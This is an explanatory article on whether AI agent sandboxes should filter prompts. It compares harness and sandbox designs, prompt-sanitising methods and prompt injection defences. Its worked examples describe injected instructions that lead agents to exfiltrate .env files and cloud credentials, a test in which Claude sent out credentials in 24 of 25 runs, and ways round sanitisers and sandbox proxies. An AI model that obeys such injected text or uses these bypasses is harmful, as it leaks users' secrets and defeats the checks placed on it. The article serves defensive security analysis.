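# Should AI agent sandboxes sanitise or filter prompts before they reach the model?

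## How an agent, its prompt and its sandbox fit together

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a command line or a web browser, in a loop. It reads what each call returns and chooses the next one until the task is finished. People use agents to write software, handle office documents and search the web, often with little supervision and on machines that also hold passwords and private files. A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, network destinations, credentials and computing resources that the agent can use, which limits the harm it can cause.

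Most sandboxes do nothing to the text that the model reads, even though hostile instructions in that text (prompt injection) are a main reason for having a sandbox. Whether the sandbox should also clean or block the text depends a good deal on which program puts the text together and whether that program runs inside or outside the sandbox.

### One turn of the loop

A model on its own can only turn text into more text. The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop. At each step, it assembles the text, sends it to the model, and carries out any tool calls that come back. The prompt (or context) is all the text the model receives at one step, usually far more than the user typed.

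*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the prompt is built for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine. The user's request comes last, after a system message, definitions of the available tools, general instructions for the model, a description of the sandbox, further instructions that Codex gathers from several sources, and a note of the current directory. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Codex sends all this as a structured list, which OpenAI's server turns into the final prompt.

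The model then either writes a message for the user, which ends the turn, or outputs a tool call. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model outputs a tool call to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends both the call and its output to the list, and sends the whole list to the model again. The output is called a tool result, and the README it contains is now part of the prompt, along with the developer's instructions and the user's request.

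A single turn can include hundreds of such calls, and the next turn starts with the history of the earlier ones. Where it can, Codex only adds to the end of the list, because OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation if the beginning of the prompt has not changed. When the list grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Until then, anything the model reads early in a turn stays in the prompt for every later call.

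The model cannot act directly in this process. The University of Vermont explains in its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the model requests a tool and the tool carries out the action. A tool call is only text until the harness acts on it. A defence can therefore inspect text before it reaches the model, or block an action after the model requests it.

### What the sandbox enforces

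Sandboxes belong to the second kind. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* separates the harness from the "compute". The harness manages the agent's loop, the model calls and the approvals. The compute is the sandbox, where files are read and commands are run at the model's direction.

A sandbox needs to restrict both files and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys (files that grant access to other computers), and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Real credentials can stay outside the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds only a limited credential for Git, the tool developers use to track and share code. A separate program called a proxy checks each Git request and attaches the real token on the way out. Limits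 on resources are the least discussed of the four, but Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that the virtual machine in Anthropic's desktop agent had four processor cores and 4 GB of memory.

Three mechanisms are common:

- An operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, restricts an ordinary program and everything that program starts.
- A container gives the agent its own view of files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine.
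- A virtual machine runs a kernel of its own on simulated hardware. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* judges this a materially stronger boundary, since an attacker who breaks out of a container reaches the host's kernel directly.

Sandboxes differ in how much of the agent they enclose. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code describes a sandbox that is off by default and covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, under permission rules. MCP servers (add-on programs that supply further tools) also run outside it, with the user's full access. Blocking a file in the sandbox therefore doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from opening it. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox also doesn't cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits.

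Permission rules and sandboxes also act at different times. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, an earlier version of the same documentation, explains that Claude Code checks permissions before a command starts, based on the command's text, and the operating system restricts the process while it runs. The operating system's restrictions hold even if a command does more than its name suggests. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also argues for enforcement by the operating system, because once a command has started another program, the harness can no longer monitor what that program does.

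None of this affects the prompt. Anthropic states in its comparison of isolation methods that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox.

### The loop inside the sandbox, or outside it

*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) compares two ways to combine the harness and the sandbox. In the first, the whole agent runs inside the sandbox, and the user's application communicates with it over a network connection. This is similar to running the agent on one's own computer, and the agent has direct access to its files. But the API key for model calls must then normally be inside the sandbox too, where an injected instruction might expose it. Tools also can't have more privileges than the code the model writes, so if the agent can search the whole web, any script it runs can too.

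In the second arrangement, the loop runs outside the sandbox, on a server or the user's machine, and calls the sandbox only to execute code. Code in the sandbox can't reach the keys, and a sandbox crash doesn't erase the conversation. However, each call that crosses the network adds a delay.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has used both. Its first version ran the entire agent in a virtual machine on the user's desktop, with access to a workspace folder that the user chose. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this helped security because no program outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine, so that when this happened Claude could still answer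 the user and help find the problem.

Anthropic describes the security impact of the move as minimal because the virtual machine still controls the files and network connections of any code that the agent executes, which is true. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, reading files in connected folders and fetching web pages in a local session now happen directly on the device, where permission checks in the application govern them instead of the virtual machine. These are also the operations that bring outside text into the prompt.

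Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, with the loop and the code together in one temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Local sessions remain available only for existing desktop installations, and on the individual Pro and Max plans only for tasks that users started on the device before October 6, 2026. The default is therefore the first arrangement again, but without its worst weakness, because the sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours and the credentials for connected services never enter it.

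Anthropic took the opposite approach with Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for other developers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design with everything in one container, where an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to find credentials. Engineers then moved the harness out of the container. The median wait for the start of the model's reply fell by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use.

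Whether the agent's loop runs inside or outside the sandbox determines what the sandbox could inspect. If the loop runs outside, the sandbox receives a command and returns a string. It never has the whole prompt, and web pages that the harness fetches itself don't pass through it. If the loop runs inside, every prompt crosses the sandbox's boundary on its way to the model provider, and a proxy there could inspect the prompt if it can decrypt the traffic.

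### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text. Role labels indicate which text has priority, but a sentence in a README can still influence the next tool call. Cambridge's guide concludes that there is no reliable way to guarantee that an agent will never be manipulated this way.

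An injection is indirect if it arrives through a tool result. NVIDIA considers indirect injection the primary threat to coding agents and says its sources include malicious repositories (shared project folders) and pull requests (proposed changes to a project), a project's recorded history, instruction files written for agents, and replies from MCP servers.

A prompt injection is direct if it arrives through the user, who may not know it is there. In February 2026, in an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included a request to read the file with the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The colleague launched Claude Code with it. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt. Anthropic explains that its defences in the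 model are based on what the user intends, and here the instruction came from the user.

Both kinds of injection differ from a jailbreak, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, for instance to get advice that the developer has forbidden it to give. A jailbreaking user is the attacker and knows what the text is for, whereas an injection is an attack on the user. The difference matters for any filter because a jailbreaker asks for something the model should refuse to anyone, while an injected instruction can be ordinary. Developers upload files to servers all day, so whether an upload is an attack depends on who asked for it and where the file goes.

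### A worked example: the README and the .env file

Suppose a developer downloads an open-source project and adds their own settings to a file named `.env`, where programmers commonly keep a project's passwords and access tokens. The program will not build, so the developer asks an agent to fix it. An attacker has written in the project's README, among the build instructions, that the build will fail until the contents of `.env` are sent to an outside address for validation. The agent reads the README, as any competent programmer would, and in this example the model treats the false claim as true.

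| What happens | Text that a program could inspect | Action that a control could block |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the repair | The request, and any instruction files that the harness adds to it | None yet |
| The model asks to read the README | The tool call | Reading the README |
| The README comes back | The README, before it joins the prompt | None |
| The model asks to read `.env` | The tool call | Reading `.env` |
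| The contents of `.env` come back | The passwords and tokens, before they join the prompt | None |
| The model asks to send them to the outside address | The command, with its destination | The command before it starts, or the connection while it runs |
| The model reports to the user | The final message | None |

Several of the chances to stop the attack listed in the table are worth little. Inspecting the user's request would reveal nothing, because the request is honest. Blocking the README would stop the attack but quite possibly also the repair. Reading `.env` is not suspicious, because missing settings are a common cause of failed builds. The file is also in the workspace, where sandboxes normally allow reading. NVIDIA's mandatory controls cover network connections, writing outside the workspace and writing to configuration files, so none of them would prevent this read. Its further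 recommendations include keeping secrets away from the agent.

A defence still has something definite to check at two points. When the README comes back, a program could scan it for the planted instruction before the model reads it. Anthropic says that proxies in Claude Code and Cowork can inspect tool results at this point. Later, when the agent tries to send the data, a sandbox can refuse the connection without evaluating the README. In its default workspace mode, OpenAI's Codex gives commands no network access. Claude Code's sandbox, when the user has turned it on, asks for approval the first time a command needs a new domain. Its built-in proxy filters by destination name and does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot detect that a file being sent is full of passwords.

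The attack can also use a single shell command that reads `.env` and uploads it. The file's contents then never enter the prompt, so a program that searches prompts for passwords cannot detect them, but file and network restrictions on the command still apply. If the model instead puts the stolen token in a web address and opens it with Claude Code's built-in fetching tool, the request does not pass through the shell sandbox, and only the permission rules can block it.

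## What sanitising or filtering a prompt can mean

When the README in the example comes back to the harness, a program can check it before the model reads it. Vendors and researchers often call this sanitising, but they mean different things by it. *GENSEC04-BP02 Sanitize and validate user inputs to foundation models*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, suggests deciding whether to accept or reject the text using keyword searches, ready-made scanning services called guardrails, and a second language model that judges whether the prompt is safe. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines prompt sanitisation as removing the attacker's words and passing on the rest. A program that hides passwords also sanitises prompts, though it does nothing about hostile instructions.

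### Five operations

Normalising characters is the simplest operation. A program checks each character against a fixed list, for example of characters that take up no space on the screen, and deletes any that are listed or replaces them with standard ones, regardless of what the text means.

Redacting secrets also changes the text, by replacing passwords, access tokens and personal data with placeholders. The program checks whether any of the text matches a known secret or the usual format of one. Redaction protects the data an attacker wants to steal, but it leaves the attacker's own text unchanged.

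Detecting and blocking works on a whole piece of text, such as one tool result, and returns either all of it or nothing. The detector estimates how likely the text is to contain an injection, and the program withholds the text if the estimate is above a threshold. One suspicious sentence can therefore prevent the agent from receiving a long document. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) object in *CommandSans* that this defence stops the agent even when only part of the text is suspect.

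Their alternative is to remove instructions from a tool result and return the rest. A small model decides whether each token (a word or part of a word) belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI, hostile or not. This makes training data easier to find, because there are plenty of ordinary examples of people instructing AI systems but few realistic examples of injections. GPT-4 labelled the data by following written rules. It marked commands, goals and rules for an assistant's behaviour, but not sentences clearly meant for a human or quoted examples of prompts. In one training text, an email asks a man called John to make a payment, and GPT-4 marked only the note below it, which tells an email assistant to send the bank statements in the inbox to an outside address.

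Das and colleagues used the smaller model as the sanitiser because it can only label tokens, whereas GPT-4 can follow instructions in the text it is supposed to clean. When they gave GPT-4 an email that told anyone looking for instructions to skip the text between certain tags, it returned the attack unmarked. AWS's second model, which acts as a judge, is presumably open to the same trick.

PISanitizer also removes instructions but finds them differently. It tells a language model to do whatever the text says, lets it produce a single token, and measures how much attention each token in the text receives, meaning how heavily the model weighs it when producing that single token. If a run of neighbouring tokens receives attention above a threshold, PISanitizer deletes the run, and it repeats the process up to five times in case there are several injections. Instructions that models readily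 follow are easier to find, which makes it harder for attackers to write an injection that is both effective and hard to detect, but legitimate instructions are just as easy to find.

A program that filters by source checks a record of who wrote the text and passes the text on only if it trusts that author. GitHub has built a filter of this kind. Rewording an attack does not help against it, because the decision does not depend on the wording. Recording the author correctly is the difficult part. Anthropic warns that a connector, which links an agent to an outside service, can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned README. The record therefore has to identify who wrote the README, not just the tool that fetched it.

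### The same five inputs

Suppose an agent is working on a software project and receives five pieces of text:

- (a) A stranger's comment contains an instruction in invisible characters, telling the agent to upload the `.env` file.
- (b) Another comment by a stranger says in plain English that AI assistants must upload the `.env` file.
- (c) A note by the project's maintainers tells agents to run the tests before committing (saving a change to the project's history).
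- (d) A security report by an outside researcher quotes the attack in (b).
- (e) The user pastes in setup steps from a colleague, and one of the steps sends the user's credentials to an outside address.

An ideal defence would stop (a), (b) and (e) and let (c) and (d) through. In the table, the source filter trusts only the user and the maintainers.

| Input | Normalising characters | Redacting secrets | Detecting and blocking | Removing instructions | Filtering by source |
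|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Invisible instruction | Deletes it | No effect | Blocks it if the detector can read the characters | Deletes it if the labelling model can read the characters | Withholds it |
| (b) Hostile instruction in plain English | No effect | No effect | Blocks it if the detector recognises it | Deletes it, because it addresses an AI | Withholds it |
| (c) Maintainers' note | No effect | No effect | Passes it if the detector judges it harmless | Deletes it | Passes it |
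| (d) Report that quotes an attack | No effect, unless the quotation contains invisible characters | No effect, unless the report contains a real secret | May block the whole report | Depends on how the sanitiser treats quotations | Withholds it |
| (e) Setup steps pasted by the user | No effect | No effect on the steps themselves | Probably passes them | Would delete honest requests too | Passes them |

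These results follow from the rule behind each operation. How reliably real software applies its rule is a matter for measurement.

CommandSans handles (b) correctly only because the comment addresses AI assistants. If the attacker writes the same demand as a build step for developers, as in the README example, it looks like a sentence meant for a human. The labelling rules leave such sentences alone, so the agent can still carry out the demand.

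The maintainers' note doesn't fit the assumption behind both sanitisers. Das and colleagues start from the principle that data should not contain executable instructions, and Geng and colleagues assume that the material a model works on generally contains none. That is reasonable for a news article, but software maintainers now write instructions for agents on purpose, and an agent that never sees the note may commit untested code. CommandSans cleans only tool results, so it deletes the note if the agent finds it while reading the project, but not if the harness loads it as an instruction file when the session starts.

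A detector that recognises the attack in (b) will probably also recognise the same words quoted in the security report. CommandSans's labelling rules make an exception for quoted prompts, but an attacker can type quotation marks too. PISanitizer has no such exception, so it would delete the quotation if a model readily followed it. Deleting it is not always a mistake, because an attack quoted for people to read might still work on an agent. After the exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in Slack, their internal chat, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the thread that would help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

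None of the five operations gives a useful defence against (e), which is the same kind of attack as in that exercise. The setup steps name the credentials file but do not contain the credentials, so there is nothing to redact yet. Redaction could help one step later if a program replaces the keys before the model sees them, but not if a single command reads and uploads the file. Anthropic says a classifier has nothing anomalous to catch here, and that a human contractor with the same script would also have followed it. A source filter passes the steps because they come from the user, whose instructions the agent should follow. Das and colleagues assume the user is trustworthy and do not sanitise the user's messages. If they did, the sanitiser would delete every request, since a request is an instruction to an AI. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network connections and file access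 work in this case.

### The comparison with SQL injection

The word "sanitising" comes from web security, where programmers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A website might look up a visitor with the command `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'Ann'`, where `Ann` is what the visitor typed. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor instead types `x' OR '1'='1`, which closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user.

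A website can prevent SQL injection in two ways. It can sanitise the input by removing or encoding dangerous characters, such as the quotation mark. Or it can use a parameterised query, sending the command with a placeholder, `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?`, and the typed text separately. The database then treats the text only as a value, so if a visitor types a complete SQL command, the database looks for a user with that name.

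A language model has no separate place for data, because instructions and data reach it as one sequence of tokens. Prompts are also harder to sanitise than SQL input. SQL gives special meaning to a limited set of characters, which a program can look for. Geng and colleagues note that a prompt sanitiser has to understand what the text is meant to do, because nothing clearly separates instructions from data.

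*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote it after finding that many security professionals misunderstood prompt injection because they assumed it was conceptually similar to SQL injection. He objects to the comparison mainly because a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only ever predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. Detecting injections, training models to prefer real instructions and marking which text is data all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have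 a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection.

He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a high-privilege program that a lower-privilege attacker tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but if they can't fix a language model, they should limit what it can do when someone confuses it. The post recommends safeguards that constrain the system's actions without depending on a model, "rather than just attempting to prevent malicious content reaching the LLM". One simple rule is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so a model that reads email from strangers gets no privileged tools. Like a source filter, this rule relies on knowing where the text came from, but it lets the agent read the text.

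In the post, David C accepts that marking external text can make attacks harder, but advises readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He is most critical of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. AWS suggests keyword searches and blocklists, and tells customers to test a guardrail on a curated list of attacks and refine it until those attacks no longer work. By David C's argument, passing such a test is little evidence that the guardrail will stop attacks worded differently.

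### How far role markers and training separate instructions from data

Messages in a prompt have role labels, and an attacker who writes a web page can't change the label of the message that contains it. Companies train their models to respect these labels. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives every instruction a level of authority.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, state such a ranking as a formal rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th role would accept, going down from system to developer, user and tool. Then:

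Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this set is not empty; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Each role further narrows the set of acceptable responses, and an instruction that would leave none has no effect. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the user's request is ignored. The formula resolves conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't separate instructions from data. In the README example, the user asks for a repair and the README contains an instruction to upload. The agent can do both, so the formula keeps the upload instruction unless a higher role has ruled it out. In a parameterised query, the database treats a value only as data, so the value can't act as an instruction.

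In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, thezvi quotes a stricter rule from the first version of OpenAI's spec: by default, models must treat instructions in quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information. A model that always followed this rule would ignore the instruction in the README. It would also have no reason to follow the maintainers' note if the note appeared in a tool result.

Training makes models follow the ranking more often. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that wrote, tested and revised attacks. Across 16 tests, the average rate at which it followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model became slightly less useful, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model in a comparison of chat answers fell from 71% to 66%. Anthropic reports lower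 failure rates for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. About 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, but the figure rose to 5–6% when attackers had 100 adaptive attempts, whereas repeated attempts do not make a parameterised query more likely to fail.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer a reason why the labels fail. They placed identical passages of web text under five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to predict the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from differences the markers caused. They then labelled user-written text from 200 real conversations as tool results. In four models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifier still gave this text a 76–88% probability of coming from a user,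 and never more than 20% of coming from a tool. The text's style affected how these models internally represented its source more than its label did.

The same measurement predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to upload a secret file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text.

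Ye and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that current models resist injections by memorising known attacks. They measured the internal activity of only four models, none of them among the largest, and GPT-5-Mini became better at resisting kinds of attack that Guo and colleagues had kept out of its training. Still, none of these results shows that a model has a firm internal boundary, because a model can learn to behave better without one. Role markers and training make a model less likely to obey instructions in a tool result, but a determined attacker can still find wording that works.

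A developer can get closer to a parameterised query by not passing on free text. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends extracting only specific fields from outside material, such as a choice from a fixed list. If a program reduces a stranger's bug report to "low", "medium" or "high" severity, the agent that receives the rating never sees any instructions the stranger wrote. OpenAI says this greatly reduces the risk but does not remove it. For instance, if a model does the extracting, text in the report might still lead it to choose the wrong value. The method also works only when the developer knows in advance which facts the agent will need. An agent repairing an unfamiliar build has to read the README because nobody knows which sentence contains the answer.

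## Why current sandboxes do not filter prompts

The sandbox around such an agent will usually let the README through unchanged. The sound reasons for leaving prompts alone mostly concern which component should filter them, and they don't show that filtering is useless.

### What five current sandboxes control

Claude Code and Codex restrict the commands an agent runs on the user's machine. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a Codex permission profile as a set of rules for files and network destinations. Docker puts the whole agent in a small virtual machine. E2B rents out virtual machines in which developers run the code their agents write, and its *Internet access* explains how to restrict the machines' connections. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* covers agents that run as automated jobs on a server, inside an open-source sandbox program from Anthropic.

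| Sandbox | Files | Network | Credentials | Inspection of prompt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code (shell commands) | Commands write only in the working directory but can read most of the computer | No domain until the user approves it | Commands can read credential files and environment variables unless the user changes the settings | None described |
| OpenAI's Codex | Commands write only in the workspace | Off by default, with optional rules by destination | The cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts | None described |
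| Docker Sandboxes | The agent reaches only the host folders that the user shares | Only allowed destinations, though the defaults include broad ones such as all of `googleapis.com` | A proxy on the host adds keys to outgoing requests, so the keys never enter the virtual machine | None described |
| E2B | The virtual machine has its own file system | Open by default, with optional lists of addresses and domains | Environment variables that the agent can read | None among the network controls |
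| GitLab's agent sandbox | Jobs write only in the current directory and a temporary folder, and can't read SSH keys | Only GitLab's own domains and local addresses, unless someone allows more | Only the environment variables that the agent platform and Git need | None described |

These sandboxes can affect the prompt indirectly. If a command can't open a file, the file's text can't reach the model through that command. Some sandboxes also protect the places where agents look for instructions. Anthropic's sandbox program blocks writes to the project folders that hold Claude Code's custom commands and subagents, and Codex makes the `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only. An agent compromised by prompt injection therefore can't use a sandboxed command to leave instructions there for the next session. But these rules depend only on a file's location, so they don't distinguish hostile files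 from harmless ones in the same folder.

Anthropic and OpenAI also change some of the text before the model reads it, but they do this outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, Claude Code summarises web search results instead of passing on the raw text, to reduce the risk of injection. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex, for the same reason, searches a stored index by default instead of fetching live pages. It still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Giving Codex full access removes the sandbox and, by default, also switches search to live results.

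### A taxonomy with no layer for prompts

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a blog post by georgebuilds, introduces an open scheme for scoring and comparing sandboxes. It divides sandboxing into seven layers: isolation from the host machine, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. No layer covers the text that the model reads. According to the post, 26 products have been scored so far. It names 18 of them, including Claude Code, Codex, E2B and Docker's sandbox.

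Each product gets a strength score from 0 to 4 at each layer, and a second score for how finely its users can adjust the control. The scheme's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines strength as follows:

| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Unrestricted network access |
| 1 | The restricted program's own cooperation | A proxy setting that the program can ignore |
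| 2 | A separate program that the operator can reconfigure | A proxy that receives all traffic automatically |
| 3 | The operating system's kernel, with no way to loosen the limit during the session | Seatbelt on macOS |
| 4 | The design of the system, because the thing to protect or attack is absent | A sandbox with no network device |

E2B scores 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials. According to the post, the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, which gives a false sense of security. A single outgoing request can leak every secret the agent can read.

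The scores should be read with some caution. The scoring guide ranks evidence from hands-on tests down to blog posts, and treats any score based only on documentation or source code as preliminary. It also caps a control's score at 1 if there is an escape hatch. Claude Code has one, since Claude can ask the user to approve running a command outside the sandbox when it fails inside. georgebuilds nevertheless gives its isolation a 3, possibly because administrators can disable that option. The lack of a layer for prompts does not depend on these scores, because the scheme excludes prompt injection on principle.

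### Injection as a cause, not a harm

A sandbox is meant to limit what an agent can do, whatever the reason for its actions. The scoring guide lists seven threats, including data theft, destructive operations and using up the host's resources. It classes prompt injection as a "vector", one of several reasons an agent might attempt something harmful. Others are hallucination, where a model makes things up, and misalignment, where it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Preventing injection is part of a separate task, getting the agent to make good decisions, and the guide explicitly assigns "context filtering" to that task. Anthropic similarly describes its own sandbox as a limit on what a "prompt-injected Claude" can do, which assumes that the injection has already worked.

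A sandbox's hardest limits work regardless of what causes the agent to act. If credentials never enter the sandbox, the agent can't leak them, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model's own error. But many sandboxes also allow exceptions, and someone has to decide when to grant them. Anthropic acknowledges that in Claude Code a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can cause a command to run outside the sandbox. Users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw. Codex can pass such requests to a reviewer agent, which allows a high-risk action only with enough authorisation from the user, so the reason for the action matters a great deal. In both products, what the agent can do depends partly on what it has read, so keeping an injection out of the prompt would make the sandbox itself more reliable.

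The other premise, that injection is a cause and not a harm, is also mostly right. An agent that reads an injection and ignores it has hurt nobody. But the taxonomy doesn't consistently leave out causes. Its seven threats include supply chain compromise, such as a malicious installation script, although the scoring guide says this is often a vector for other threats. The guide also lists compromised dependencies (outside code that a project relies on) as a vector. In some attacks, the injection leads almost directly to the harm. In David C's example of the CV with hidden text, the harm is the model's wrong answer, which limits on files and connections do not affect.

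Even if both premises always held, they would show only that sandboxing and prompt filtering are separate tasks. Vendors already combine separate tasks, such as limiting memory and protecting credentials, in one product. georgebuilds says that people need both sandboxing and alignment, and that neither replaces the other.

The division can still mislead a buyer. The post recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. In one example, combining Claude Code with nono, a local sandboxing tool, leaves only resource limits uncovered. A buyer who then adds a tool for resource limits has a complete scorecard, even if no program checks what the model reads.

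### Where the prompt passes, and who could read it there

A more practical reason is that file and network checks do not reveal what a prompt contains. When an agent runs `cat README.md`, the program makes system calls, which ask the kernel to open and read the file. An operating-system sandbox checks whether the program may open that path. The request does not indicate whether the text will end up in a prompt. The harness assembles the prompt later and encrypts it with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, before sending it to the model provider. A filter that checks network addresses can tell that data is going to the provider, but not what the data contains.

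How hard it is to access prompts depends on where the agent's loop runs. Claude Code usually runs its loop outside the sandbox. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* points out that Claude Code has independent proxy settings for the main program's traffic and for traffic from sandboxed commands. The main program sends the prompts, so a filter on the sandbox's proxy would never receive them.

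A developer can instead use Anthropic's `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting to make Claude Code send its model requests, unencrypted, to a proxy of their choice. The proxy can read and change each request before forwarding it to Anthropic. This works equally well without a sandbox, which suggests that such a filter is an addition to the harness rather than to the sandbox.

Developers who write their own harness and use E2B only to run code don't need to intercept anything. The harness already has every tool result in readable form and can call a filter before adding the result to the prompt.

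Even if the loop runs inside the sandbox, an ordinary proxy at the boundary can't read the model requests. The agent asks the proxy to open an encrypted tunnel to the provider, and the proxy passes along data it can't decrypt. To inspect the text, a proxy has to decrypt the request, check it and encrypt it again. In Anthropic's instructions for setting this up, the developer runs the proxy outside the agent's container, installs the proxy's certificate so that the agent trusts it, and routes the agent's traffic through it. Anthropic warns that managing the certificates adds complexity. For model requests alone, the developer can avoid certificates by using the redirect setting here too.

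Docker may have already built much of what a prompt filter would need. Its proxy has to read outgoing requests to add API keys to their headers. If one of those keys is for the model provider, the proxy presumably handles the whole prompt in readable form. Docker also routes traffic to and from MCP servers through a gateway on the host, so some tool results pass through another program outside the virtual machine. Docker's security documentation describes rules for which destinations and tools an agent may use, but it doesn't describe any inspection of the text for injected instructions.

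The taxonomy's definitions also allow a filter at this point. Under the scoring guide, only controls that inspect a request's content, including its body, get the highest score for network granularity. The body of a request to a model provider is the prompt. A proxy that reads these requests and rejects some of them would therefore count as a fine-grained network control, even though the guide classifies context filtering as alignment.

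A proxy at the sandbox boundary would have less information than the harness, which receives each tool result once, together with the tool call that produced it. The harness resends the whole conversation at each step, so the proxy would have to find the new text in every request. It could identify tool results by their role labels, but it couldn't determine who wrote the text in them, such as a README, so it couldn't filter by source unless the harness supplied that information.

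Anthropic says the proxies that can inspect tool results in Claude Code and Cowork also enforce rules on files and network access, so one component can do both jobs. Prompts are hard to read from a sandbox, which is a good reason to put the filter in or near the harness rather than leave it out.

### Limits that a tester can check

Developers can also check whether a sandbox works, which they can't do with a prompt filter. For example, they can try to open a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox and see whether it fails. The taxonomy comes with a program, ast-probe, that automates such tests. The developer copies it into the sandbox, where it tests which files it could write to, tries network connections and searches for credentials, then produces a score for each layer. Under the scoring guide, these results take precedence over scores based on documentation. The program can't detect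 logging that happens outside the sandbox and fails to recognise some virtual machines.

No equivalent test exists for a detector, because an attacker can always try a new wording. If a detector misses 1% of attacks and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better. In a sandbox with no network device, attempts to send data out fail however many times the attacker tries.

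OpenAI's *Sandbox* similarly says that Codex users can rely on enforced limits and not only on the agent's intentions. Anthropic says any probabilistic defence will miss something. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead without asking the user. Anthropic reports that the classifier misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude goes further than it should, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. These figures don't measure how well a prompt detector would do, because the classifier judges actions, not prompts. But Anthropic concludes that a fixed boundary is needed for the cases a classifier misses, and this applies to prompt detectors too.

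Sandboxes can also fail, because they contain software that can be wrong. Claude Code's network proxy checks only the host name, so a program may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one through the encrypted connection, a technique known as domain fronting. Codex checks whether a host name resolves to a private address before it allows a connection, but an attacker can change the address after the check. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" and says it reduces the risk without eliminating it. Cowork's custom proxy let an agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account because the upload went to Anthropic's own API, which was an allowed destination.

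A sandbox may also fail to start. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code then shows a warning and runs commands without it. GitLab does the same unless an administrator or a group owner has made the sandbox compulsory, in which case the job stops. This requirement only checks that the job has a command called `srt`. GitLab warns that a project which supplies its own software image controls what that command does, so the requirement can't guarantee isolation for such a project.

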